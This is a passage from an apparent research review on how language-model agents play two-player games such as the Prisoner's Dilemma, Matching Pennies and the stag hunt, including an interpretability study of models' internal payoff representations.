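High scores in the McGill benchmark do not show that language-model agents play best responses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any policy of the other player. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in that game, which is possible only if at least one copy of the model did not play a best response.

Pure choices in Matching Pennies do not prove that a model misunderstands the game. Foster read 68 explanations from games with the higher prizes, including 48 by Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. In all 48, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then settled on one action. Some column players chose the action with the higher equilibrium probability, and others broke the tie by choosing the one with higher joint earnings. Either action is a best response to the equilibrium mixture, but a predictable choice gives the opponent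 a reason to stop mixing.

Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules based on the share of stag reports matched the agents' choices about equally well. They caution that this fit does not show that the models use any of the rules.

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, examined the internals of four open-weight models as they played 144 two-player games with two actions each. The models tended to favor the action with the higher average payoff against an opponent who plays both actions equally often. When the two average payoffs were equal, three of the models chose each action about half the time. This rate is averaged over four versions of each prompt, so it could hide a fixed preference for one position, as Foster's averages did.

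A simple classifier could predict a model's own payoff advantage from its internal activity, but it predicted the opponent's no better than chance. The models may encode the opponent's incentives in a form that the classifier can't detect. If they don't encode them at all, they would have difficulty computing a best response to a strategic opponent.

A model may represent information internally without using it to choose. After controlling for the actual payoff advantage, Ferraz and colleagues found that the internal signal reliably predicted choices only in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, even though the base version made almost identical choices.
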